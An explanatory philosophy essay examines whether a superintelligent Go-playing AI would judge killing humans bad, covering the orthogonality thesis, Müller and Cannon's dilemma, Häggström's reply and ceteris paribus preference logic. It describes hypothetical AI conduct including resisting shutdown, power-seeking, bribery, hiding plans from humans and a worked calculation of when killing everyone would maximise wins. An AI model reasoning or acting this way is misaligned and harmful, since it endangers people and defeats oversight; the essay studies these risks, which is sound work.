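# Would a Superintelligent System Conclude That Killing Humans Has Negative Value?

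## The disputed sentence and the terms needed to judge it

Philosophers of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether a machine far more intelligent than any human would recognise, because of its intelligence, that killing people is bad. The disagreement bears on existential risk from AI, the risk that AI causes human extinction. A well-known argument that AI poses this risk assumes that great intelligence can serve almost any goal, including deadly ones. In 2021 two philosophers and a mathematician argued the point using the example of an imaginary player of the board game Go.

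Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, call this player AlphaGo+++. It is a massively improved version of AlphaGo, the program with which the company DeepMind beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and it is extremely good at finding ways to win. Müller and Cannon write down fourteen thoughts that such a system might have. On the usual picture of AI risk, they say, four of these are accessible to it:

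1. It can win by bribing its human opponent, so it will rob a bank to get the money.
2. It cannot win once someone has turned it off.
3. The more it dominates the world, the better its chances.
4. "I should kill all humans because that would improve my chances of winning."

The other ten are supposedly out of its reach:

5. Winning through better play is more honourable than winning through bribery.
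6. It is responsible for what it does.
7. Dominating the world would mean suppressing others, perhaps with suffering and violated rights.
8. "Killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal."
9. Keeping a promise is better than breaking it, other things equal.
10. Stabbing the human hurts them, which is a reason to avoid it, other things equal.
11. Some things matter more than its winning at Go.
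12. Consistent goals beat inconsistent ones.
13. "Some goals are better than others."
14. The most overall utility is better than the least.

Müller and Cannon find the line between the lists arbitrary. A system that can see how bribes, off-switches and an opponent's death bear on a game of Go is already considering much more than the board, and they ask why it should not also consider its own goals.

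The ten "inaccessible" thoughts are of different kinds, though. Number 7 is mostly a forecast, and a system planning to dominate the world would need such forecasts. Number 14 is almost trivially true for any agent that maximises utility, provided the utility is its own. Number 8 matters most, because a system that accepted it would have at least some reason to drop the plan in number 4.

It also drew the sharpest reply. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, copied five of the thoughts into his own list, where the plan to kill all humans is number (3) and the disputed sentence is number (4). He holds that the disputed sentence is false for an agent that values only Go wins, so if AlphaGo+++ never comes to believe it, that may be because the system is intelligent enough to avoid a mistake.

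### Goals and utilities

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it serves another goal. Dung's *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* (2024) uses the example of money, which people want for the things it buys. AlphaGo+++ has a single final goal, winning at Go, and the first four thoughts are all about means to it. Staying switched on and gaining power are useful for nearly any final goal, so writers on AI risk expect very different systems to pursue them. The disputed sentence mentions no further goal that sparing humans would serve, so it looks like a judgement about what is worth having for its own sake.

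Decision theorists usually express goals as a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Since an agent rarely knows for certain what its actions will lead to, the standard approach is to multiply the utility of each possible outcome of an action by its probability and add up the results. The sum is the action's expected utility, and on this theory a rational agent picks the action with the highest expected utility. As Müller and Cannon point out, this is a theory of how agents should choose, and people often choose otherwise.

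Suppose AlphaGo+++ gives a win the number 1 and a loss the number 0. Suppose also that honest play would win 95 per cent of the time and a bribe would raise that to 98 per cent. Then:

- honest play: 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95
- bribery: 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 0 = 0.98

So the system offers the bribe. The dishonesty of bribing doesn't affect the calculation, because the utility function assigns values only to wins and losses. If the designers had subtracted 0.1 from every outcome that involves a bribe, bribery would score 0.88 and the system would play honestly, with no change in its intelligence.

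If we subtract 10 from every utility in the original example, a win counts as −9 and a loss as −10. Honest play then has an expected utility of −9.05 and bribery one of −9.02, so the system still bribes, even though every outcome now has a negative utility. Arbital's online explainer *Utility function* makes the same point about an agent choosing between ice creams, whose behaviour stays the same if we multiply all its utilities by 2 or by 12, or add 5 to each. The zero point of a utility scale is a convention, as it is on the Celsius scale.

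In the disputed sentence, "negative utility" has to mean *lower utility than not killing*. It cannot mean a number below zero, since anyone could move that number above zero without changing any choice the agent makes. The sentence compares an outcome in which the system kills all humans with one in which it does not, and "everything else being equal" means that the two outcomes otherwise match. When Häggström says that the utility of killing everyone is "exactly zero" for the Go player, the charitable reading is likewise that the difference in utility between the two outcomes is zero.

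The sentence has a second gap, which is that Müller and Cannon compare utilities without saying whose utility function they mean. Häggström takes it to be the system's own. It could also be one that counts human welfare, or one that measures what is objectively good, if anything is. Much of the disagreement comes from switching between these readings.

### The orthogonality thesis and the argument for risk

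Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which Müller and Cannon quote, defines a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The real AlphaGo does not qualify because it can only play Go.

Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, also gave the debate its central claim, the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that "more or less any level of intelligence" can, in principle, go together with "more or less any final goal". He pictures intelligence and final goals as perpendicular axes of a graph, with every possible agent a point on it. He uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. A highly intelligent artificial mind might therefore want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay, or to make as many paperclips as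 possible.

The words "more or less" allow for some unusual exceptions. Bostrom notes that a very unintelligent system may lack the memory to hold complicated goals, and that an intelligent system with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. In *General purpose intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong concedes that the thesis is false "taken literally" and defends a narrower version. He sets aside goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complex to use, such as one that would take five planets' worth of material to write down. None of these exceptions concerns ethics, and Müller and Cannon likewise assume that "more or less" implies no ethical limit.

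The thesis is also weaker than it can sound. Bostrom claims only that nearly every combination of intelligence and final goal is logically possible, not that all are equally likely or that engineers could easily build any of them. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives a careful version, in which being very good at means-ends reasoning "doesn't guarantee" that a system will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare.

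Müller and Cannon reconstruct the standard argument for existential risk from two premises. The first, which they call the singularity claim, is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis, which they shorten to "Any level of intelligence can go with any goals." The supposed conclusion is that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, because a system we cannot control could have any goals, including ones whose pursuit kills us. Müller and Cannon accept both premises on suitable readings but object that the two rely on different notions of intelligence.

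The argument needs less than the full thesis. Dung observes that the risk depends on whether a superintelligence could have morally bad goals, and the thesis may well be stronger than that. Finding a few goals that no superintelligence can have would not by itself remove the worry. That would require showing that the dangerous goals are impossible, or at least very unlikely.

Some critics think the dangerous cases are unlikely. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario "highly unrealistic" because it completely separates intelligence from values. In living things the two developed together, and what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive. This is a fair point about evolved minds, but applying it to artificial ones requires a further argument that they acquire their values in a similar way. Even then, those values might not include concern for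 human beings.

### If it is so smart, why would it not know better?

Many people first respond to the paperclip story by objecting that a superintelligence would reason well about ethics and so would not keep a goal that requires killing people. We will call this objection the moral-reasoning reply. One commenter in a LessWrong discussion, *Evidence for the orthogonality thesis*, had heard people say in several conversations that surely a smart AI will be able to tell right from wrong, if humans can. Armstrong wrote his paper against the same instinct, which he words as "if the AI were so smart, it would figure out the right morality".

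Serious people, including the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, hold versions of this view. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson grants that a superintelligence devoted to paperclips could exist, but he rejects the "practically-relevant version" of the orthogonality thesis. He thinks that education has improved people's goals as well as their ability to reach them, and that separating intelligence from goals usually takes some effort. A paperclip maximiser would have mastered human moral philosophy, if only to deceive us, without ever applying it to its own goal, which Aaronson finds possible but far from trivial.

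His main historical evidence is the Second World War. He says most first-rate scientists despised Nazism, with Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan among the few exceptions. Dung defends the orthogonality thesis but uses the same history to show why the reply is attractive: if Einstein and his colleagues could see through Nazi ideology, a far greater intellect should see through a plan to kill everyone. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because many of the scientists who left Germany were Jews whom the regime had driven from their posts, and they hardly needed exceptional intelligence to oppose it. The scientists were also human beings who had grown up among other people and cared about some of them before learning any physics.

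People outside philosophy often infer goodness from intelligence. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, ran nine preregistered studies with 3,895 participants in total. In one, 353 people in the United Kingdom read about either a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI, described as having high or low intelligence. The instructions defined intelligence only as the ability to achieve whatever goal the agent is working towards, which is close to Bostrom's sense. Participants still expected the more intelligent agent to know more about morality and to be more motivated by it, that is, more concerned to avoid harm, help others and be fair. The effect was much larger for expected moral knowledge than for expected moral motivation (a partial eta-squared, a standard measure of effect size, of 0.50 against 0.16).

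A follow-up with 362 people described Tom or OmegaAI as starting out with low intelligence and becoming superhumanly intelligent after a breakthrough. Participants expected moral motivation to increase in both cases, by 1.07 standard deviations for OmegaAI and 0.56 for Tom. These findings show that people do hold the expectation behind the moral-reasoning reply, but not whether it is correct.

### Four questions inside one

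To ask whether AlphaGo+++ could "think" the disputed sentence is to ask several things at once. A person can think about a claim without accepting it, accept a claim that is false, and accept a true claim without doing anything about it. So there are four questions:

1. Can the system consider the sentence?
2. Is the sentence true?
3. Would the system believe it?
4. Would it act on it?

Whether the system can *consider* the sentence depends mostly on definitions. Humans can consider it, and a superintelligence by definition outperforms humans in virtually every domain. Tests of how existing AI systems handle moral questions also give some empirical support for the view that the system could consider it.

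Whether the sentence is true is harder to settle, because that depends on whose utility it refers to and on what "everything else being equal" holds fixed. If the utility is the system's own, the answer depends on the goal that its designers and training gave it, so the theory and practice of specifying goals are relevant. If "utility" means objective value, the question belongs to metaethics, the branch of philosophy concerned with whether there are moral facts and how anyone could know them.

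Whether the system would *believe* the sentence depends partly on whether the sentence is true. If it is false, more intelligence should make the system less likely to believe it. If it is an objective moral truth, intelligence may still not be enough to discover it. The evidence comes from conceptual work on intelligence, from metaethics, and from experiments on the moral judgements that AI systems give, although what a system says may not be what guides its behaviour.

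*Action* is a separate question, because a system may not act on its moral beliefs. Dung allows that a superintelligence might be better than anyone at writing ethics papers and still not care what it morally ought to do. Decision theory bears on whether an agent would give up its final goal after thinking it over. Studies of humans can show how far moral knowledge and moral reasoning change what people do, and experiments now put AI systems in situations where their choices would lead to deaths or save lives. A system may also spare people without believing that killing them is bad. For example, a Go-playing system that gives human life no value will leave people alone if killing them would not help it win.

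## Conceptual argument: does intelligence include avoiding false conclusions about value?

The list of thoughts near the end of Müller and Cannon's paper illustrates a more general objection. They believe that the usual argument for existential risk from AI relies on "intelligence" changing its meaning between premises, which would make the argument invalid even if both premises were true. "Feathers are light, and nothing light is dark, so no feathers are dark" is invalid in the same way, because "light" changes its meaning.

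### The dilemma

Müller and Cannon use *instrumental intelligence* to mean skill at finding ways to reach a given goal. *General intelligence* is the full range of human cognitive abilities, which they take to include reflecting on one's goals and sometimes changing them.

They find the singularity claim, the premise about loss of control, plausible for general intelligence, because the people who make it imagine an agent like us but far more capable. They find the orthogonality thesis plausible for instrumental intelligence, because a good method of planning will serve any goal. Both premises may be true on these readings, but the conclusion doesn't follow because they concern different abilities. General intelligence presumably contains instrumental intelligence, but that doesn't fix the argument, because the orthogonality thesis would then hold for only part of the intelligence of the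 machine that escapes our control.

Müller and Cannon argue that using general intelligence throughout the argument would not repair it, because the orthogonality thesis would then lose its plausibility. Humans have general intelligence, and a person raised to count grains of sand could reflect on that goal and take up something else. To save the thesis, its defenders would have to hold that a superintelligence cannot reflect on its goals, can but would not, would never revise them, or would revise them without changing what it does. Müller and Cannon say all four suggestions conflict with the fact that humans reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

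If "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence throughout the argument, the singularity claim becomes the doubtful premise. Programs already play Go and chess better than any human, and they threaten nobody. A chess program has no information about anything beyond the board, not even what the pieces look like, and it is hard to see how more skill of the same kind would make it a danger to humanity.

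Cannon posted the paper online in 2021 and invited readers to find mistakes, and both sides conceded some points in the discussion that followed. One reader pointed out that most people who worry about AI think a superintelligence *could* escape human control, not that it certainly would. Müller agreed that the argument might not need the stronger claim. He also restated the dilemma so that it no longer depends on the word "intelligence". The question becomes whether one system can meet both conditions for being dangerous. It must be capable enough to escape our control, which requires seeing beyond its immediate task. It must also be able to have any goal at all, which Müller took to mean that it cannot reflect on its goals.

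This version of the objection is clearer, and it also shows where the objection is weakest. A system might have a terrible goal and still be perfectly able to reflect on it.

### Stepping outside the game

Müller and Cannon support the dilemma with an argument about *frames*. A frame is roughly what an agent treats as relevant to its problem. Their main example, described by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, is a chess computer told to maximise its chess performance. After much self-improvement, it works out that more computing power, a secure supply of electricity and its own survival would all help. It might then study its opponents' psychology and conclude that the safest course is to divert all energy to itself or to kill everyone. The computer becomes dangerous only because it considers things outside the frame of chess moves.

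People often do this. An adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both to have fun and let the child win, or may leave the board because something more important has come up. Müller and Cannon also compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders, and his problem stays much the same throughout the battle. The general has to keep working out what the problem is as the situation changes, and she may decide to lose a battle to win the war.

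Müller and Cannon think that anyone who describes a dangerous AI is describing one with general intelligence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, for example, expects a coffee-fetching robot to realise that it "can't fetch the coffee if it's dead". Müller and Cannon ask why a robot that can realise this could not also realise that reflecting on its goals is relevant. The line between their two lists therefore seems arbitrary to them.

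The examples don't quite support this. The general who gives up a battle to win the war is still choosing means to a goal she never questions. Müller and Cannon need the ability to question the goal itself, as a general would if she asked whether her side deserved to win. The adult at the chessboard is a better example, but a reader in the online discussion noted that a different parent, with just as wide a view, might play to win so that the child learns how hard the world is. Looking beyond the board gives both parents more to consider, but it doesn't determine what they want.

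A machine could also consider everything that affects its goal without ever questioning the goal. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) quotes a fairly simple recipe for such a machine from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn about superintelligence. If it is possible to answer the purely factual question of which actions would lead to how many paperclips, then connecting the answer to whatever moves the machine's limbs produces an agent that seeks paperclips. The agent takes into account everything that affects the number of paperclips, including banks, off-switches and people, but it never has to judge whether paperclips are worth having. The paper is careful about applying this to existing systems, because developers train current AI to predict the next piece of text, and it isn't obvious that the result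 is an optimiser of this sort.

Another reader offered a counterexample from theoretical computer science. AIXI is a mathematical description of an agent that predicts its surroundings by an ideal method and picks the actions that earn the most of a given reward. Even its simplified version would need more computation than the universe allows, but in theory it is superintelligent and its goal never changes. A third reader objected that AIXI can't reason about its goals, and Müller remarked that the paper makes the same point. I think this answer hurts the paper's argument more than it helps, because the other half of the dilemma required that a system without such reflection could not be dangerous. AIXI appears to be exactly such a system, with nothing to stop it from treating humans as obstacles. Since nobody can build it, the example shows only that the idea of such a system contains no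 contradiction.

### Two meanings of "accessible"

Häggström thinks instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises, and says he would be "hard-pressed" to name any aspect of intelligence that doesn't serve some goal. He answers the charge of arbitrariness by arguing that the word "accessible" is ambiguous. A proposition is *weakly accessible* to an AI if the AI can think about whether it is true, and *strongly accessible* if the AI can also conclude that it is true.

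In the weak sense, a superintelligence can access every thought on both lists, since humans can consider them all. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from the definition of superintelligence, and predicts that such systems will reason about morality better than any human can, without the framing effects and confirmation bias that distort our judgements. So Müller and Cannon would be right to call the distinction arbitrary if anyone did hold that AlphaGo+++ can think about bribes but not about promises.

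A system that is able to question its goal may not do so before acting on it. One participant in the online discussion imagined a system that is brilliant in every domain but too busy pursuing its goal to question it. It destroys all life, fills the galaxies with computers, and proves every possible theorem about Go, and only after 30 million years does it consider that perhaps Go didn't matter. The participant didn't expect this to happen. Still, even someone who believes that reflection would eventually correct a bad goal needs a reason to think it would do so in time to prevent the harm.

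For strong accessibility, Häggström adds another proposition to the list: "The moon is made of green cheese." A more intelligent agent could find this proposition less accessible, because it is false and intelligence involves rejecting falsehoods as well as accepting truths. He takes "more intelligent" to mean better on at least one dimension of intelligence and worse on none. So if AlphaGo+++ never concludes that killing all humans has negative utility, we can't infer that something is missing from its mind. We first have to know whether the conclusion is true, and Häggström thinks it is not true for an agent that cares only about winning at Go.

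This seems to me an advance on the question of what the system can "think", but it doesn't favour either side. Both can agree that intelligence includes avoiding false conclusions about value and still disagree about which conclusions are false. If the designers had given the system a goal that includes human survival, the disputed sentence would be true of it, and more intelligence would help the system reach that conclusion. Müller and Cannon could use the principle too. One of their supposedly inaccessible thoughts is that some things are more important than winning at Go. If that is a fact, an agent that avoids false conclusions won't keep believing that only Go matters.

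The principle is also only a tendency. Evidence can mislead an intelligent agent, and the agent may be wrong about itself. Häggström assumes that his imagined machines clearly understand their final goals, an understanding he thinks humans lack. A system that had learned mostly from human writing might lack it too. It could sincerely report that killing people would lower its utility, because that is what people report about themselves, while something else governed its behaviour.

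### Whose utility?

Häggström's verdict depends on reading "utility" in the sentence as the Go player's own utility. He anticipates the objection that he is assuming *subjectivism*, roughly the view that things are good or bad only relative to somebody's goals. If he is, he has begged the question, because Müller and Cannon are asking whether a superintelligence would look beyond the goal it started with.

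In his defence, they introduce AlphaGo+++ as a system that maximises expected utility, and an agent maximises its own utility. A reader who sees "utility" again a few lines later will naturally take it the same way.

But Müller and Cannon seem to have meant something else. In the online discussion, Müller explained another sentence from the same list, "Maximal overall utility is better than minimal overall utility". They had used "utility" in Jeremy Bentham's sense, for pleasure and the absence of pain, so the sentence means that a world with a lot of pleasure is better than a world with a lot of pain. Müller added that readers don't have to agree with this, only find it worth considering, and that on their interpretation the orthogonality thesis implies that a system cannot consider it. He didn't say how to read the disputed sentence, but it would be odd for "utility" to have a different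 meaning there, only six lines earlier.

If utility means Bentham's balance of pleasure over pain, the green-cheese argument no longer applies. Killing all humans would lower the world's balance, provided that human lives are on the whole pleasant, and a superintelligence should be good at finding out whether they are. Häggström responds by rewriting the sentence so that it doesn't depend on the AI's goal, once in terms of pleasure minus suffering and once in terms of violations of the Ten Commandments. He grants that the Go player could work out that either version is true, but imagines it responding "Yes, but so what" and returning to its plan to kill everyone.

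So the claim that the sentence is false does beg the question, if we read "utility" as Müller says he intended. The objection doesn't apply to the claim that believing the sentence would not motivate the Go player. That second claim is easier to dispute if the sentence states an objective moral truth, because some philosophers think nobody can fully recognise such a truth and remain indifferent to it.

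Several participants in the discussion denied Müller's remark that the thesis rules out even considering such thoughts. One of them, who believes in objective moral truths, accepted that a paperclip maximiser could know that making paperclips is wrong, but asked how that knowledge would change what it does. Müller and Cannon do give the stronger reading in their paper, where they write that the thesis "denies any relation between intelligence and the ability to reflect on goals". But Bostrom's thesis is about which levels of intelligence can be combined with which final goals, and it does not restrict what an agent can believe, consider or reflect on. Dung, who replied to Müller and Cannon's paper in 2024, also thinks they misconstrued the thesis. He says a superintelligence will probably be able to reconsider its goal but may have no motive to change it.

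I think the rejoinder is correct, and it removes most of the dilemma, because the thesis no longer needs a system that is incapable of reflection. Müller and Cannon can still make the more modest suggestion that reflection on goals tends to lead somewhere good. Müller said in the discussion that the results of reflection are presumably not random. A reader replied that this isn't enough for safety, since machines might reliably arrive at a moral view on which humans are evil beings who have enslaved them. *Meta-ethics and AI* also expects a superintelligence's ethics to diverge from ours, possibly beyond our understanding. The paper infers this largely from the definition of superintelligence, which is a weak basis for a prediction, but it does show that "better at moral reasoning than we are" and "agrees with us" are separate assumptions.

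### A human who has to win at Go

One reader tried to show what it would be like to be AlphaGo+++. Imagine that last night someone locked every other human, including your children, in a secret prison and put you into a lifelike simulation. The "people" you meet there are unconscious. Somewhere in the simulation is a Go board. If White wins, everyone goes free, but if Black wins, your captors will torture all of humanity forever. You have good reason to be certain of all this.

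You would bribe Black's player without hesitation. You would carefully protect your own life, collect as much power as you could, and get rid of any simulated person who might find good moves for Black. If someone told you that it is more honourable to win by superior play, you would understand the words and ignore them. If they told you that some things are more important than winning at Go, you would wonder what those things could possibly be.

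The story helps show how an agent could have every thought on the first list and be unmoved by most of the second without being stupid. It is less helpful on the disputed sentence. You are playing for the sake of the real humans, so you accept that killing real humans would be terrible, and you are ruthless towards the simulated figures only because you believe they can't suffer. Müller and Cannon could say that you are a moral agent with unusual information.

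The reader saw this problem and explained that the strange beliefs only help a human get into the right state of mind. A real Go maximiser wouldn't need them. It could answer any quiz question about consciousness and suffering correctly and still care about people as little as we care about the coloured blocks we smash in the video game Breakout. But the dispute is about whether a very intelligent agent could know all that and not care, so the story illustrates the orthogonality thesis more than it supports it.

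### Three different beliefs

A good part of the disagreement disappears once we separate three things that a system might believe:

- Killing all humans would lower my own utility, everything else being equal.
- Humans place an enormous negative value on the killing of all humans.
- Killing all humans is wrong.

Whether an agent's belief about its own utility is true depends on what the agent wants. Russell compares chess with suicide chess, a variant in which players try to *lose*. The pieces and moves are nearly the same, but "It's bad to lose your queen" is usually true in chess and usually false in suicide chess. A chess player and a suicide chess player could agree on every fact about the position and still disagree about what to do next. Similarly, AlphaGo+++, with its single goal, should reject the belief that killing people lowers its utility.

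A superintelligent system should accept the belief about humans, probably before it has thought much about ethics. A system that plans to kill everyone has to expect people to resist, and it can't predict how hard they will fight without knowing how much they want to live. This knowledge could make it more dangerous by helping it hide its plans from us. It might also lead the system to leave us alone if a fight looked too risky, but its assessment of the risk could change.

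Whether the system would believe that the killing is wrong depends on what wrongness is, which its knowledge of Go and of human wishes does not settle. Müller asked the forum whether reasoning about morality has a logic or whether anything goes. One participant answered with the example of a device that looks like a calculator but gives 7 for 2 + 2. You could say that the device is broken, that arithmetic is subjective, or that the device is doing something other than addition, and the participant thought these were just different ways to describe the same thing. Another disagreed because further investigation could rule out some of the descriptions. That seems right for the calculator, since an engineer could open it and find a loose wire, but to decide whether a machine that kills people and sees nothing wrong with it is broken, we would first have to agree on what counts as working properly.

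Much of the force of Müller and Cannon's example comes from treating these beliefs as interchangeable. A superintelligence could obviously find out that humans value their lives, and that most people think mass killing is wrong, but killing people could still leave a Go-playing system's own utility unchanged. Moving from one belief to another in this way is the same kind of mistake that Müller and Cannon find in the standard argument's use of "intelligence".

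### Would a better definition of intelligence help?

Some people argue that a machine whose only goal involves Go or paperclips is not really intelligent. A commenter in *Evidence for the orthogonality thesis* usually answers them by setting the word aside and asking them to picture a machine that examines every possible action and mechanically picks the one that leads to the most paperclips. When they object that such a machine "would not be truly intelligent", he asks why the definition matters if somebody might build it. They usually concede that the machine could be very dangerous because it is so efficient, which is what he meant by "superintelligent" in the first place.

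He wins the point about words, but that doesn't show that the machine would be as efficient as he supposes. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* describes what it would take to prove him wrong. It compares two agents that make paperclips. One is a superintelligence that wants something else and makes them because aliens are paying it. The other wants paperclips for their own sake. If the second agent could keep its goal only because a defect in its ability to reflect stopped it from noticing how pointless paperclips are, it would be less intelligent than the first, and the orthogonality thesis would be false. Dung similarly argues that critics need to show that an agent must have certain final goals before it can have, or learn, certain problem-solving abilities.

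According to Dung, the philosopher Peter Railton thinks that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other, partly because psychopaths show cognitive deficits. If so, a machine that became superintelligent would by default also become morally competent, and engineers couldn't easily remove that competence without damaging its other abilities. Dung replies that being morally competent is not the same as being motivated to act morally. That is a good reply if Railton means only that the machine would know right from wrong. But if learning well requires caring about some of the things people care about, becoming superintelligent would also shape the machine's goals. We would need evidence about how machines learn to know whether it does require this.

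The same goes for how likely a dangerous combination of intelligence and goals is. *a tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes people who warn about AI for moving from the claim that an unfriendly system is possible to the claim that we have a substantial chance of building one. Thinking about AlphaGo+++ can at best establish the possibility. It doesn't show how often real training would produce such a system.

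Even if Müller and Cannon are right about what "intelligence" means, not every powerful machine would be safe. They accept that an AI with purely instrumental intelligence, which they would not call a superintelligence, could do very significant, perhaps even catastrophic, damage if people design or use it badly.

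## Formal analysis: what "everything else being equal" holds fixed

Häggström's verdict that the disputed sentence is false for the Go player depends on its closing phrase, "everything else being equal". He counts Go wins as part of "everything else", so the two outcomes have the same number of wins and cannot differ in anything the player values. Someone who left the wins out could reach a different verdict. Logicians have studied clauses of this kind, usually under the Latin name *ceteris paribus*, since the 1950s, and their definitions help explain how the clause affects the sentence's meaning.

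### Comparing outcomes that match

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) traces the subject to Sören Halldén's 1957 book on the word "better" and Georg Henrik von Wright's *The Logic of Preference* (1963). Von Wright's version of the clause is a principle called amplification. An agent prefers p to q, in his sense, exactly when it prefers "p and r" to "q and r" and "p and not r" to "q and not r", for every basic statement r that doesn't occur in p or q.

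*Everything Else Being Equal* (van Benthem, Girard and Roy, 2009) illustrates the principle with rainwear. If you prefer a raincoat to an umbrella, other things being equal, you prefer the raincoat whether or not you have your boots. You may still prefer an umbrella with boots to a raincoat without them, but amplification excludes that comparison because it changes two things at once.

Computer scientists came to the clause through a practical problem in early planning programs, which worked towards goals defined as yes-or-no conditions. Wellman and Doyle (1991), in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, use the textbook example of a hungry monkey whose goal is to have bananas. Outcomes with bananas differ in how long the monkey took to get them, how good they are, whether it slipped on a peel, and whether it wins the state lottery ten years later, so many of them are worse for the monkey than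 many outcomes without bananas. Wellman and Doyle concluded that having bananas is a goal if the monkey prefers having them to not having them *with the rest of the outcome unchanged*.

Leaving the clause out forces ties between options that people may not value equally. Suppose that every well-paid job is at least as good as every badly paid one, and that every job with short hours is at least as good as every job with long hours. A well-paid job with long hours must then be at least as good as a badly paid job with short hours, because of the pay, and also at most as good, because of the hours. So the two jobs are equally good, whatever anyone feels about money and leisure. *Representing Preferences as Ceteris Paribus Comparatives* (Doyle and Wellman, 1994) states a general theorem that any set of such judgements about logically separate features leaves only three ranks: best, worst and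 everything in between.

Without the clause "everything else being equal", the disputed sentence would also be indefensible. It would imply that every outcome in which the system kills all humans is worse than every outcome in which it spares them, including one where they live in unending agony.

Van Benthem and his co-authors make the clause precise by adding a set of statements, Γ (gamma), that lists what has to be equal. Two outcomes x and y are equal relative to Γ, written x ≡Γ y, when exactly the same statements in Γ are true in both. Adapted to the disputed sentence, with u for the utility function, their approach gives this definition:

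> Killing is worse than sparing, with Γ equal, if and only if u(x) < u(y) for all outcomes x and y such that the system kills all humans in x, spares them in y, and x ≡Γ y.

In words, take any two outcomes that agree on everything in Γ. If the system kills everyone in one and spares them in the other, the one with the killing has the lower utility. At least one such pair must exist, because a claim about all pairs is trivially true when there are none. (Wellman and Doyle are slightly more lenient. For them, sparing people is a *strict goal* if it is never worse than killing in a matching pair and is better in at least one.)

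The comparison now depends on what Γ contains. If Γ is empty, any outcome with the killing can be compared with any outcome without it, so the case of unending agony is allowed again. If Γ contains "some humans are alive", no outcome with the killing matches any outcome without it, and there is nothing to compare. Someone who says "everything else being equal" has a Γ between these extremes in mind but hasn't specified it.

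### Equal or normal

People also use *ceteris paribus* more loosely. A man who says he prefers red wine to white, other things being equal, may only mean that he prefers it in normal circumstances, so he can order white with fish without contradicting himself. Van Benthem and colleagues call this reading "all other things being normal". It restricts the comparison to ordinary meals and implies nothing about others. On the reading "all other things being equal", he would have to prefer red both with and without fish, which he doesn't.

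The difference matters for a Go-playing system that depends on people to run the power stations and replace broken processors. In normal circumstances, killing those people would make it lose games. So "killing all humans has negative utility, all else being normal" could be true of a system whose only goal is winning. It would become false once robots could do that work, even though the system's values had not changed.

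Many moral rules have the "normal" form. People say that killing is wrong but allow exceptions, such as self-defence, without listing them all. But a complete logic for that form also needs an account of which situations count as normal, and van Benthem and his co-authors suspect that such an account mixes an agent's beliefs with its preferences. Müller and Cannon wrote "equal", and their sentence seems to be about what the system values, so the rest of this analysis uses the stricter reading.

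### The Go player's zero

Write each outcome as a pair (d, w). The first number, d, is 1 if the system kills all humans and 0 if it doesn't. The second, w, is the number of games it wins, against other programs as well as against people. A player that cares only about winning has the utility function u(d, w) = w. If "everything else" means w, and w is 100, then

u(1, 100) − u(0, 100) = 100 − 100 = 0.

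The result is the same for any other number of wins, so the disputed sentence is false of this player, as Häggström says. "Killing all humans has *positive* utility, everything else being equal" is also false of it. In Doyle and Wellman's terms, killing is *comparatively neutral* for the player. Deleting d from the description of every outcome would lose nothing the player cares about.

Von Wright explained preferences through the changes an agent would welcome or resist, which gives the zero a practical meaning. Suppose a button would kill everyone and leave the player's wins at exactly 100. The player would not give up a single game to press the button or to stop somebody else from pressing it.

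### When the number of wins can change

Real opportunities to kill everyone would not leave the number of wins alone. With its rivals gone and more computers at its disposal, the system might win 120 games instead of 100. If it lost the people who maintain its hardware, it might win only 40. The differences in utility are then

u(1, 120) − u(0, 100) = +20

u(1, 40) − u(0, 100) = −60.

The player places no value, positive or negative, on killing itself in either case. Killing has positive utility in one and negative utility in the other only because of its effect on the games. If the player thinks it has a probability q of managing without human maintenance, killing has the higher expected utility when 120q + 40(1 − q) > 100, or q > 0.75. A player that is 70 per cent confident in its robots therefore spares everyone, but a successful test of the robots could raise its confidence enough for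 it to choose killing.

A theorem by Wellman and Doyle covers this situation. A *framing*, in their terms, is a way of describing outcomes by a list of features, and is unrelated to Müller and Cannon's frames. Suppose that in some framing neither a condition nor its opposite is a strict goal. Then either the agent is indifferent to the condition in every framing, or the condition is a strict goal in some framing and its opposite is a strict goal in another.

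The Go player is a case of the second kind. We can replace w with b, the number of games the system would have won without killing anyone. If killing adds 20 wins, then w = b + 20d. When b is 100, the outcome with the killing has 120 wins and the outcome without it has 100, so killing everyone is now a strict goal, "everything else being equal". If killing instead reduces wins by 60, the same kind of description makes sparing everyone the strict goal. The player ranks outcomes by w throughout, and only the pairs of outcomes that count as matching have changed.

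If "everything else" includes whether the robots are good enough, neither killing nor sparing humans is a goal. Wellman and Doyle give the example of another raincoat, which its owner likes to wear in the rain and not otherwise. With the weather fixed, wearing it is better in rain and worse when it is dry, so neither wearing it nor leaving it at home is a goal. Killing is likewise better for the player with good robots and worse without them. Programmers can store such preferences in a conditional preference network, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. Each feature has a table that records what the agent prefers, given the features on which that preference depends. The Go player's table would have two rows, one for good robots, where the player prefers killing, and one for inadequate robots, where the player prefers sparing.

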